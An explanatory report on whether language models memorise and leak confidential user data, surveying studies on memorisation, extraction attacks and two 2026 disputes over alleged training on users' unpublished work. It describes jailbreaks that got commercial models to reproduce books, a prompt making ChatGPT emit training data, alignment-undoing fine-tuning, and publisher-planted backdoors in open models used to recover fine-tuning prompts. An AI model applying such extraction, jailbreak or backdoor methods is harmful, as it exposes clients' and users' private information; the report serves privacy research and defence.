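|---|---|---|---|
| Completes the standard confidentiality notice | Yes | Close to zero | Says nothing about the figure |
| Completes the key sentence with "$4.2 million", unlike models trained without the memo | Yes | High | At or near 19.9 bits |
| Ranks the figure 1,000th of 1,000,000 and writes another one | No | Small in probability, though possibly large on a logarithmic scale | About 10 bits |

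### Memorising the words and learning the fact

A model can learn that a client would pay $4.2 million without being able to reproduce the sentence containing that figure. It can also reproduce a sentence but fail to use the fact in it to answer a differently worded question. Copyright disputes tend to be about the wording, but a lawyer's duty of confidentiality covers the information, so a paraphrase can harm the client as much as a quotation.

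Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*, show that a model can reveal facts from its training data without repeating the original wording. Task bots handle jobs such as booking restaurants and trains. Developers train them to write a structured summary of what the user wants at each turn of the conversation. The researchers recovered summaries from the training data, including one for a user who wanted an expensive restaurant and a train for two from Cambridge to London King's Cross. That summary contained none of the user's sentences, so a test for verbatim copying of the user's messages would have missed the leak.

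If a newspaper reports the settlement, a later model may learn the amount from the article, so its correct answer would not be evidence that anyone trained on the memo.

### What makes a model memorise

Repetition has the best-documented effect. In an OpenAI study, *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on tasks such as rewriting emails. They planted canaries whose replies contained a random four-digit code, so the maximum exposure was 13.29 bits. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, codes that appeared eight times reached a median exposure of 4 bits. At 16 appearances they reached the maximum, and the model often reproduced them exactly.

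Memorisation of a code also depended on how often the other canaries were repeated. Codes that appeared only twice were not detectably memorised when every other canary also appeared twice, but they were when the training data included canaries repeated many more times. The frequent canaries may have taught the model to attach a code to a name, which made the rare codes easier to learn. The risk to one client may therefore depend on what other people's conversations contain.

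Memorisation also depends on when the text appears in training. Schwarzschild and colleagues placed eight copies of each canary in the first, middle or last fifth of a 20-billion-weight model's training. With a constant learning rate (the setting that controls the size of each adjustment to the weights), median exposure was 3.68 bits for early copies and 13.29 for late ones. When the learning rate shrank during training, as is common, median exposure was 8.76 bits for early copies and 1.32 for late ones. If a provider mixes the memo into its data at random, the risk therefore depends partly on where in training the memo happens to fall.

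Larger models generally memorise more. *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested two versions of Meditron, a medical model, on the clinical guidelines in its training data. Given 50 tokens of a guideline, the version with 7 billion weights reproduced at least 30 consecutive tokens of the text in 10.5% of cases, and the version with 70 billion did so in 21.8%. The increase can be smaller. When Pappu and colleagues trained models directly on preferences, going from 2 billion to 7 billion weights raised memorisation by 1.3 percentage points.

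Training for more passes over the same data also increases memorisation, and stopping when the model performs best does not prevent it. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model to diagnose patients from hospital records. Its accuracy on new patients peaked after seven passes, but memorisation had already risen substantially by the third or fourth. After seven passes, the model could continue 7.5% of training records with 30 matching tokens in a row. This rose to 11.6% after ten passes, when accuracy had started to fall.

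Models are especially likely to memorise unusual text. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment with 400 trained models in which the texts with high counterfactual scores tended to be unconventional, such as passages in capitals, tables, bullet lists and multilingual text. Savine found that a model fine-tuned on reports of drug side effects was best at continuing the passages that were most predictable to it after training. This is compatible with the survey's result, because predictable text is easy to continue even without memorisation, and memorising a passage makes it more predictable. In professional text, the unusual parts are often the confidential ones, such as a strange combination of symptoms or an odd indemnity clause.

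### Why a long client matter resembles repeated data

A chatbot usually processes the earlier conversation again each time it answers. If the developer turns every reply into a separate training example, with the preceding conversation attached, a memo pasted at the start appears in every example. Zhang and colleagues found the same repetition in their task bots. In a ten-turn conversation, a preference stated in the first turn also appears in the summaries for the other nine, unless the user changes it. The researchers were better at recovering these early, repeated details than longer summaries from later in the conversation.

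A lawsuit can last for years, and a lawyer may paste the same background into many conversations about it, including the client's name, the disputed contract and the settlement ceiling. Twenty such conversations with ten replies each could generate 200 training examples that contain these details. Developers often remove duplicates from their data, which reduces memorisation, but software that detects near-identical documents may keep all 20 conversations because the lawyer asked something different in each.

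### Training on the reply, the prompt or both

How much those 200 examples matter depends on where the figure appears in them, because ordinary chat fine-tuning trains the model to predict only the assistant's reply.

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested what happens when a reply contains a secret. They fine-tuned the 20-billion-weight model on about 10,000 banking queries, some of which contained a made-up customer name and code. In one version, the code appeared in both the query and the reply. After 64 repetitions, median exposure was below 1.2 bits when the researchers hid the code and asked the model for it. When the code appeared only in the reply, exposure reached the maximum within 16 repetitions.

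The difference arises because a model can copy a code that appears in the query, but can predict a missing code only by associating it with the customer's name or other details. A model trained with the code in the query also copied a substitute code every time. So a reply that repeats "your $4.2 million ceiling" from the memo in the same prompt may be much less dangerous than it looks.

A privacy filter would therefore recreate the condition in which memorisation was strongest if it removed the figure from the lawyer's message but missed it in the assistant's reply. The same could happen if a developer cuts off the start of a long conversation and keeps a later reply that mentions the figure. The edited clinical notes that Jeong and colleagues studied carry a similar risk, because many of them contained facts that were absent from the model's input.

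If the memo appears only in the prompt, training only on replies reduces the risk that the model memorises it but does not rule it out. Zhang and colleagues state that their task bots do not memorise the user's messages, because training never optimises the model to generate them. They infer this from the training loss and did not try to extract the messages. Their claim is plausible for verbatim text, but a prompt still influences how the weights change, even if the loss excludes it. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) tests for memorisation of personal data that appears only in inputs, using synthetic and real datasets, and treats the resulting leakage as an underexplored vulnerability.

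Some developers train on both sides of the conversation. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, studied models that can fill gaps anywhere in a text, not just write from left to right. They fine-tuned two such models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, on 10,000 pairs of prompts and replies, training them to predict both. The models reproduced the training reply exactly from its prompt in just over 10% of cases, and the user's prompt from the reply in 1.8% and 3.4% of cases, although the 3.4% figure varied considerably between training runs. Some prompts may have been guessable from the replies, and all were at most 100 tokens long, so a long memo would be harder to recover in full.

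The two studies used different training targets and different kinds of model, so their results do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that a developer's choice of target strongly affects whether a user's own words are at risk.

### Ratings and reinforcement learning

Pappu and colleagues found that a model memorises far less when the data reaches it only through a reward model. To test something closer to a confidential detail, they inserted made-up file paths containing people's names and project titles into about 1,500 programs, so that each path appeared around 15 times. After direct fine-tuning, the model reproduced the right path in 50% of cases. When they used the same programs only to train the reward model, which passes on a single score that can convey little about a name, the fine-tuned model never reproduced the right path.

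Models trained directly on preferences memorised nearly a fifth of the ordinary programs but only 0.6% of those with the made-up paths. This makes it hard to predict whether they would memorise a settlement figure.

Later reinforcement learning does not reliably erase what fine-tuning has put into the weights. Of 319 programs that a model had memorised during fine-tuning, 43% to 47% remained memorised afterwards. The model also reproduced file paths in 54.8% of cases before reinforcement learning. That rate did not change when the developers strongly penalised the model for departing from its earlier behaviour, but it fell to 12.6% when the penalty was weak. These experiments date from 2024 and mostly used a model with 1.8 billion weights, although tests on a larger model also found little memorisation from the reward model or from reinforcement learning prompts.

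Barbero and colleagues give a reason not to treat reinforcement learning as safe. They recovered some training questions word for word, and found that training had made some questions about a million times more likely, from roughly 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 100,000. They could not explain the mechanism. Their finding is compatible with the very low memorisation rate that Pappu and colleagues measured for prompts, since a low rate still allows for some memorised examples.

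### Measurements on hospital records and business email

Li and colleagues provide some of the most detailed measurements of how models memorise real confidential text. They fine-tuned two models with 8 billion weights on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health, then gave each model the start of a record. They counted a record as memorised if the output contained at least 30 consecutive tokens from the rest of it.

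| Model | Tokens of the record supplied | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 50 | 0.00% | 2.29% |
| Llama 3 Instruct | 500 | 7.24% | 28.17% |
| Med-Llama-3 | 50 | 0.00% | 4.63% |
| Med-Llama-3 | 500 | 8.82% | 30.52% |

Before fine-tuning, a model given 500 tokens of a record already matched 7% to 9% of the records, presumably because hospital notes are repetitive and contain standard phrases. Measuring what fine-tuning adds therefore requires a comparison with the untuned model. Fine-tuning raised the rate by about 21 percentage points. Someone who has 500 tokens of a patient's record already knows a lot about the patient, so the lower rates with 50 tokens better reflect the risk from a stranger.

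The researchers left the records identifiable to see what the fine-tuned Llama model would retain. Across 10,000 outputs, it reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers confirmed that each piece was in the corresponding record, but some ages could be correct by chance, and some of the names may belong to doctors.

De-identification would have removed many but not all of these details. When the team read 200 outputs that overlapped substantially with the records, they found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed. They also found 98 sensitive details outside the standard definition, including histories of substance use, family circumstances and unusual treatments.

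Li and colleagues also examined Me-LLaMA, a model with 13 billion weights whose developers had trained it further on medical text, including the hospital records database MIMIC-III. It reproduced 30-token runs from that database in 15.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for the general-purpose Llama 2. That version of Llama 2 had only 7 billion weights, so the comparison is imperfect, but size alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

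A lawyer's files resemble business correspondence more than hospital notes. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned models on 10,000 emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, with five passes over the data. They then hid the email addresses in training messages and gave the models the surrounding text. One gap-filling model recovered 1.4% of the addresses before fine-tuning and 40.5% afterwards. For phone numbers, its rate rose from 0.3% to 28.9%. An ordinary left-to-right model of similar size recovered 35.9% of the addresses from the preceding text alone, so the problem is not limited to the newer gap-filling design.

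These rates come from a demanding scenario in which somebody already has the whole message except for the hidden detail. That can happen in litigation, where parties exchange redacted documents. Further fine-tuning on general instructions reduced the recovery of email addresses but had little effect on the recovery of phone numbers. The researchers suggest that general training overwrites ordinary language more readily than arbitrary numbers. If they are right, a settlement figure might still be recoverable after the wording of the memo that contained it no longer is.

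### One conversation among billions

People who paste confidential text into a chatbot often tell themselves that one conversation among billions cannot matter, and the evidence partly supports them. In the email experiments, secrets that appeared twice left no detectable trace unless other canaries appeared more often, and most records in the Yale study were not reproduced from a short opening.

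But the relevant training set often contains far fewer than billions of examples. Developers train first on vast amounts of text and then on much smaller sets. The open model OLMo 2, which Barbero and colleagues examined, was trained on 22.4 terabytes of text in its first stage. Its later stages used 939,000 examples, then 378,000, then 29,900. Kleine Buening and colleagues noticeably changed a model's behaviour with only 14,000 logged conversations. A provider might collect billions of conversations and select a small fraction for training. The memo would then either be left out and have no effect, or be part of a fairly small set. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) points out that earlier research on personal data concentrated on initial training and large public datasets, so its results may have little bearing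 on small private ones.

A model can also retain a passage that appears only once in its training data. Tiwari and colleagues examined a set of such passages that researchers use to test extraction. About 40% were common phrasing, but that does not explain the remaining 60% or so.

Schwarzschild and colleagues measured the effect of one appearance more directly. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight image-and-text model on 10,000 examples, some of which had a random code in the reply that was not in the input. Codes that appeared once had a median exposure of 4.11 bits among 20,000 candidates, which corresponds to a rank of about 1,160, compared with about 10,000 by chance. When the data also included other codes that appeared 8 or 16 times, that median rose to 6.99 bits, or a rank of about 157.

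At that rank the model would be unlikely to print the code by itself. But an opponent in a lawsuit might already have narrowed the client's limit to a dozen figures, rather than 20,000 equally plausible ones. If the model gave one of those figures even a slightly higher probability, that could be useful in a negotiation.

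## What extraction attacks have recovered from trained models

A memorised settlement figure can harm a client only if somebody extracts it from the model. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, describes memorisation as a fact about a model's weights and extraction as a fact about its outputs. A model can therefore memorise text that nobody manages to extract. An attacker's chances of extracting it depend on their access to the model and what they already know about the text.

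### Attackers' access and knowledge

Most people who might want the memo can only chat with the model. Others can do much more with it.

| What the attacker has | What it allows | Who might have it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat access | Sending prompts and reading replies | Any user, including the opponent in the lawsuit |
| Access to fine-tuning | Training a private copy of the model and questioning that copy | Customers of providers that sell fine-tuning as a service |
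| The weights | Calculating the probability of any text, controlling how the model picks tokens, and retraining it freely | Anyone, if the model is open; the provider's staff or a thief, if it is closed |

Some software interfaces also return the probabilities of individual tokens, which gives a customer part of what the weights would.

An attacker who knows nothing about the memo can only generate large amounts of text and search it for something interesting. One who has a prefix, the words just before the secret, can test whether the model continues it correctly. An opponent in litigation might get a prefix from a redacted copy of the memo or from the firm's usual wording. Someone who knows only the client's name can ask about the client, but this works only if training linked the name to the figure.

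An attacker may know several scattered facts about a person and want to infer another. Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues study this situation in *Fragments to Facts* (2025). In their medical example, an attacker knows that a patient has hypertension and uses a model trained on patient data to try to find out whether the patient also has osteoarthritis. They ran a similar test on summaries of criminal cases, with 748 summaries in the training set. There, the attacker knows some details of a person's case, such as a weapons charge, and tries to infer others, such as a prison term. The researchers expected legal records to be harder to attack than medical ones because legal language overlaps more with everyday language.

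### Why repeated queries matter

Chatbots usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Privacy*, describe a way of measuring extraction that takes this into account. It estimates how likely the model is to reproduce a passage, where older tests checked only whether it did so in one attempt. If one query yields the text with probability q, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of n queries yields it is:

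P = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If the model completes the key sentence of the memo with the right figure 0.1% of the time, an attacker has a 50% chance of seeing the figure after about 693 queries and a 95% chance after about 2,995. If the rate is one in a million, a 50% chance takes about 693,000 queries.

A lawyer who asks a chatbot about a client a few times and gets nothing back has learned very little about what the model memorised. If each query has a 0.1% chance of extracting a particular figure, even 100 queries would miss it about 90% of the time.

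An attacker also has to recognise the right answer. Among 693 replies, the true figure would appear 0.7 times on average. If the model also gave a wrong figure, $5 million, in 3% of its replies, that figure would appear about 21 times. An attacker with the model's weights could calculate the probability of each figure without sampling, but would still have trouble telling a memorised figure from a plausible guess unless they also had an earlier version of the model that had not been trained on the memo.

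Short secrets are easier to extract than long passages. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 90%, it reproduces a 50-token passage about 0.5% of the time and a four-token figure about 66% of the time. A model could therefore reveal a client's settlement limit even if tests for long verbatim passages find nothing.

### Web text from GPT-2 and ChatGPT

In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted training data from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. They prompted it with short strings from the public internet and searched Google by hand to see whether its outputs appeared online. They confirmed about 600 memorised sequences, roughly 0.00001% of the training data, according to *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023).

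That tiny share could mean that the attack was weak or that checking its results by hand was too slow. To find out, Nasr and colleagues ran much the same attack on nine open models whose training data is public, so software could check the results. They generated a billion tokens from each model and counted any run of at least 50 tokens that also appeared in the training data. They found between 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised strings per model, which showed that the attack had been working far better than checking by hand could confirm.

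Researchers found that a limited test can greatly underestimate what a model has memorised. One model with 6 billion weights produced about 590,000 different memorised strings in its first billion tokens of output, and more than 30 million after they generated 500 times as much text.

ChatGPT, tested as GPT-3.5 Turbo, at first appeared to reveal training data about 50 times less often than any earlier model. Researchers then found a type of prompt that made it stop responding in its usual chatbot style and produce training data 150 times as often as under earlier attacks. With $200 worth of queries, they recovered over 10,000 examples, which they confirmed by comparing the output with nine terabytes of public web text. They estimated that a larger budget would yield more than ten times as many.

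According to the researchers, quoted by Security Affairs, ChatGPT printed a real email address and phone number, and this happened "rather often" during the attack. The attack did not work on any other commercial model they tried. They gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it.

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) is the later conference version of this research. It presents two attacks that undo a model's alignment, the training that makes it follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Alignment had made memorised text harder to extract but had not removed it, and the attacks recovered thousands of training examples from commercial models, including ChatGPT.

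### Books from open and commercial models

Researchers have extracted much longer passages of books from models. In 2025, Cooper and colleagues recovered nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, after supplying only a short opening. Because they had the weights, they could control how the model picked tokens and get the same result every time.

*Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether books could also be extracted from commercial models, which have safeguards against it. In August and September 2025, the researchers gave four models the opening words of a book and tried to get the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued the text when asked, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did so only after a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The researchers supplied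 no more of the book after the opening, and counted only nearly verbatim passages of at least 100 words.

| Model | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered | Longest passage | Cost after the model first complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

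The researchers used different settings for each model, so the results can't be used to rank the models by safety. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but this doesn't mean it had memorised only that chapter. Its refusals were inconsistent, and it sometimes fulfilled a request it had refused earlier.

The jailbreaks also illustrate why a safeguard that blocks 99.9% of attempts will probably fail against somebody who can make thousands of them. For this book, Claude 3.7 Sonnet first complied after 258 attempts and GPT-4.1 after 5,179.

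Harry Potter was close to a best case for the attack. Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that Llama 3.1 70B was already known to have memorised well, and most of their experiments still recovered no more than 10% of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced over 94% of four books, two of them out of copyright, but none of the models got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel. As a control, the researchers tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and the attack failed on all four models, as expected.

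GPT-4.1's attempt to reproduce *A Game of Thrones* is more relevant to a confidential memo. The model wrote scenes with the novel's characters and similar events, but no passage was close enough to the original to count as extracted. Anyone with the novel can see which details the model invented, but an attacker who obtained a convincing memo about the client, including a settlement limit, would have no original to compare it with.

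### Records and conversations from fine-tuned models

Developers usually use web pages and books in the first stage of training a model, and are more likely to use customers' conversations in the smaller later stages. *Differentiation-Based Extraction of Proprietary Data from Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2025) points out that earlier extraction studies of language models had focused on the first stage.

In a 2024 post, *Precise Detection and Extraction of Training Data from LLMs*, the research group SAFR AI reported extracting more than half of the training set from fine-tuned models. Its attacks needed either the model's weights or its raw scores for each token. Du and colleagues note that research on extracting fine-tuning data often assumes the attacker has the model's weights from both before and after fine-tuning. An opponent in a lawsuit would have neither set of weights for a closed commercial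 model.

The task-bot study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest to testing whether customers' conversations can be extracted. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 8,438 booking conversations, then tried to recover the bot's summaries of users' requests from the probabilities the model gave to its tokens.

With no information about any user, researchers generated 10,000 outputs and found 336 different summaries that matched the training data. Most were short and generic. The researchers then ranked the outputs by how likely each was to match. The top 100 contained 26 matches with an existing ranking method and 42 with a new one they designed.

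The attack worked much better when the researchers supplied part of a real summary, as an attacker who knew half of somebody's travel plans might do. In the best case, over 70% of the 100 top-ranked summaries were correct, and so were all the individual details in them.

These percentages measure how often the attacker's best guesses were right, so a figure of 70% does not mean that the attack recovered 70% of the conversations. The scoring was also generous, because a detail counted as correct if it appeared anywhere in the training data, even in another user's booking, and a summary counted if it matched part of any real one. A guess of a train for two on Friday, for example, would probably match somebody's plans by chance.

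As the researchers supplied more details about the user, the share of correct summaries fell, and it recovered only after they had supplied more than six. This was partly because the same opening could lead to many different requests. Similarly, an opponent who knows the parties, the contract and the court may not get much closer to the settlement limit, because those facts are consistent with many different limits.

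Law firms and software vendors that fine-tune open models themselves also face a risk from the models' publishers. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang et al., 2026) shows that a publisher can build in a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only the publisher knows how to trigger. If a firm later fine-tunes the model on client files, the publisher may be able to recover the training prompts by querying the fine-tuned model. The researchers tested several defences, and none worked satisfactorily.

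### Using fine-tuning to expose earlier training

Fine-tuning can also expose text that a model memorised in earlier training. Javier Rando, one of the researchers behind the 2025 attacks on commercial models, fine-tuned ChatGPT through OpenAI's public service to weaken its alignment, and the model then reproduced parts of *New York Times* articles. Cooper explains that such an experiment measures memorisation from earlier training, not of the fine-tuning data.

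Fine-tuning through a provider's service also produces a separate copy of the model, and everyone else continues to use the original with its safeguards intact. Extracting text from the copy is good evidence that the original had memorised that text, but it doesn't show that an ordinary user could extract it.

Whether this distinction matters depends on the harm. A publisher worries that many readers will get a book from a chatbot without buying it, but few readers would fine-tune a model to do so. A client can be harmed if one opponent learns their settlement limit from a memorised memo. The opponent would need fine-tuning access to the model that memorised it, but the client could be harmed even if no one else had that access.

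Cooper wrote the September 2026 note because people involved in copyright lawsuits wanted to cite *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, a paper reporting that fine-tuned models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a copyrighted book. The paper fine-tuned models to turn plot summaries into prose, then gave them detailed summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. It generated 100 versions of each excerpt and counted every run of five or more words that matched any part of the book.

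Cooper objects that five-word matches often occur by chance, and that a detailed summary supplies many of the right names, events and phrases. The usual minimum for claiming extraction is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. For 24 of the 243 book-model combinations, the paper reported that the model had memorised 20–51% of the book, although no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words. The paper also did not test books published after the models were trained, which would have shown how many matches occur without memorisation.

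Cooper has some stake in the dispute, having helped develop competing measures of memorisation, but these objections are convincing. They don't apply to the paper's longest matches, which run to about 460 words and Cooper accepts as genuine.

A lawyer who suspects a leak could make a similar mistake. If the lawyer describes the dispute in detail and asks what the client would pay, a capable model might infer $4.2 million from the description. The 37-word standard can't show whether the model memorised the figure, because the figure is only a few tokens long. Finding out requires a comparison with a model that never saw the memo.

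The cost of extraction is also less of a deterrent when the target is a secret. Cooper estimates that generating the text for one of the three models in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* cost at least $11,500 for 81 books, or about $140 per book. That is far more than scattered fragments of a novel are worth, but very little for a litigant who wants to know an opponent's settlement limit.

### Reviving private data that a model seems to have forgotten

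Later training on other material can make a model stop revealing something it had memorised. *Sleeping Secrets* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether fine-tuning could bring such information back without the attacker having any of the original records. The tests used six small open models, the largest with about 4 billion weights. The models had learned to associate people with their email addresses from Enron email data, and further training on unrelated text had then made them worse at recalling the addresses.

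The researchers fine-tuned each model on answers it had generated. They could then recover 6 to 21 more of the 100 target addresses, depending on the model. The largest gain was in GPT-2 Medium, from 42 to 63 addresses.

Li, Chen and colleagues tested whether the fine-tuning had simply made the models better at guessing, since email addresses often follow from people's names. They applied the same changes to a matched version of GPT-2 Medium that had not been trained on the target addresses. It got 13% of them right both before and after. Some addresses were therefore guessable, but the gain depended on the model having been trained on them.

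The gain also depended on having a pattern to exploit. When the researchers replaced the addresses with random strings, recovery stayed at 1%. In an earlier version of the experiment, they excluded addresses at Enron's own domain, and recovery barely changed, from 46.0% to 46.7%. It also barely changed, from 71.0% to 71.3%, in a model that had undergone unlearning (training meant to suppress specific information).

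A settlement limit resembles a random string more than an email address, because nobody can work it out from the client's name, so this attack would probably not recover the $4.2 million figure.

An attacker who already has some genuine records is more dangerous. When the researchers fine-tuned one model on 50 real pairs of names and addresses, recovery of other people's addresses rose from 21% to 70%. Fine-tuning on the model's own answers raised it to 30%. A former employee who kept some of a firm's old files might be able to do something similar, but only with a model they could fine-tune.

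Like Rando's experiment, the study concerns altered models. It shows that a model's failure to output a secret is weak evidence that training has erased it, but it doesn't show that someone using the unaltered model could learn the secret.

### How a client's memo differs from a famous novel

None of these experiments recovered a customer's conversation from the weights of a commercial model. The attacks on commercial models recovered books, news articles and other text from the web. To test whether conversations and private records could be extracted, researchers attacked models that they had trained on data they already had.

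This may be partly because such a leak is hard to confirm. Nasr and colleagues counted ChatGPT's output as training data only if it matched their collection of public text. If the model had printed a lawyer's confidential memo word for word, they would not have counted it.

The memo would also be much harder to extract than a bestseller, because a famous novel may be copied and quoted many times in the training data, while the memo may appear in only one conversation. Judging by the random codes that Schwarzschild and colleagues planted, a single appearance may leave q so small that trying to extract the memo by chatting with the model would be hopeless, though an attacker with the weights could still see that the figure had become more likely.

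A stranger who got the figure would usually have no way to check it, but the opponent in the lawsuit could test it by making an offer slightly below the suspected limit and seeing how the client responds.

The provider could measure the risk because it has both the weights and the conversations. It could test how often its model reproduces details from conversations used in training, compare that rate with the rate for a model trained without them, and publish both without revealing what anyone wrote.

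## How to tell whether a model learned from someone's private work

People who suspect that a provider trained on their work rarely have access to its models or records. They usually argue from a coincidence. They gave the tool unpublished work and the provider's later model produced the same thing, so they conclude that the provider must have trained on it. Coincidences like this started two disputes in autumn 2026, one over a famous mathematics problem and the other over a newly found enzyme system.

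### What the argument leaves out

The conclusion can be false even if both premises are true. The provider must also have selected the conversation for training before it closed the later model's dataset, and the later output must match the private work in some way that the model could not easily have got elsewhere.

A match between a model's output and someone's private work has at least five explanations other than training on that work. The model may have produced the result independently, or drawn on public sources that the user had also read. Somebody may have told the provider's staff about the work. A person or program may have put the text in the model's context window. Staff may also have read the conversation in the logs and used what they learned, which could harm the user as much as training would, even though the model's weights would not change.

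How much a match proves depends on how likely it would have been without training:

odds of training after the match = odds before × P(match | trained) / P(match | not trained)

Suppose a mathematician thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a provider trained a model on an unpublished draft. If a model trained on the draft would prove the theorem 60% of the time, and one that never saw it 30% of the time, then a proof from the model doubles the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Suppose the proof also repeats an arbitrary constant from the draft, such as 0.3917, where any small number would have worked. If a trained model would do this 5% of the time and an untrained one 0.001% of the time, the constant alone would multiply the odds by 5,000. The mathematician would still have to rule out a leak by a colleague, since a leaked draft would contain the same constant.

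### OpenAI and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in finite time. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in a personal capacity, spent about a year on related problems, using Claude and Codex. On 15 August 2026 they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, with a smooth outside force. On 8 September OpenAI published one for Navier–Stokes, also with a smooth outside force.

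In a statement released the day before, Buckmaster wrote that the pair had put all their drafts into Codex. He had asked OpenAI staff whether their model had been trained on those sessions or had access to them. They replied that it did not consult users' data, but nobody answered when he asked again about training. The word "forced" had alarmed him because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route. But he also wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI had used the data and was not accusing anyone.

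Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that Buckmaster had heard OpenAI had adopted the pair's method, but in his statement he mentions only tips that information about their progress had reached the company.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) gives the company's account. OpenAI began training a new model on 28 August and, on 1 September, heard rumours that two of the Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. It then assigned groups of AI agents to every open problem. The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, two of which allow an outside force, and OpenAI gave different versions to different groups. About 100 agents first solved the Euler problem without a force. A group of about 10,000 then solved Navier–Stokes with a force on 5 September. This account weakens Buckmaster's suspicion about the word "forced", because OpenAI could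 have got the idea of using a force directly from the official problem.

OpenAI says its proofs differ significantly from the pair's. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that the company's Euler proof used totally different means, according to its mathematician Sébastien Bubeck, but that its Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both teams relied heavily on public work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed that method over several years. OpenAI's agents could also read a stored copy of the internet.

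Both sides agree that OpenAI started after hearing a rumour. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a bug can now be enough for somebody to find it using AI agents. A competitor that hears a problem has been solved knows where to spend its money, even if the rumour contains no mathematics. OpenAI said a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

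The company's denial became firmer within a day. On 8 September it wrote that nobody had accessed specific user data to solve the problem, but it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* reports that the company told *The New York Times* the next evening that Buckmaster's Codex prompts from the previous two months could not possibly have influenced the system, including through training.

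If that is right, it rules out Buckmaster's prompts about the August Euler proof, which were probably the most valuable. It doesn't cover the earlier months of the project or any prompts by Alpöge. Drafts from those months might have conveyed the general direction, though not the finished proof. The sentence OpenAI gave the newspaper also doesn't explain why any influence was impossible. Closing the training set in early July would account for both the certainty and the two-month limit, but this is a guess.

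OpenAI researcher Noam Brown wrote that nobody had looked at the pair's prompts, according to TNW's *OpenAI's Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit*. Bubeck also denied using the pair's prompts or proofs to prompt the company's models. Outsiders cannot check either statement without OpenAI's records.

The rumour, the published papers and the official problem are enough to explain the resemblance without any training on the drafts, but they don't rule that training out. The type of account Buckmaster had might rule it out, but Live Science could not establish which type it was. He writes that he paid OpenAI a large bill from his own research funds, which fits either a personal or a business account.

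In November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof of a Navier–Stokes blowup with no outside force, according to the mathematician Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (November 2026). The pair say they have closed a loophole in OpenAI's proof, according to Shaw's *Tristan Buckmaster closes OpenAI loophole in Navier–stokes Equations proof* (2026). The new result strengthens their mathematical standing but gives no evidence about what OpenAI's model was trained on.

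### Anthropic and the CRISPR-like enzymes

Anthropic faced a similar complaint that September. It had announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026).

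Mestre did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Biologists at Anthropic could have used their own expertise to steer the agents towards a promising group of enzymes, without anyone training a model on the team's conversations. The agents could also have found the enzyme system unaided, since it exists in nature and any search of the right DNA sequences could turn it up.

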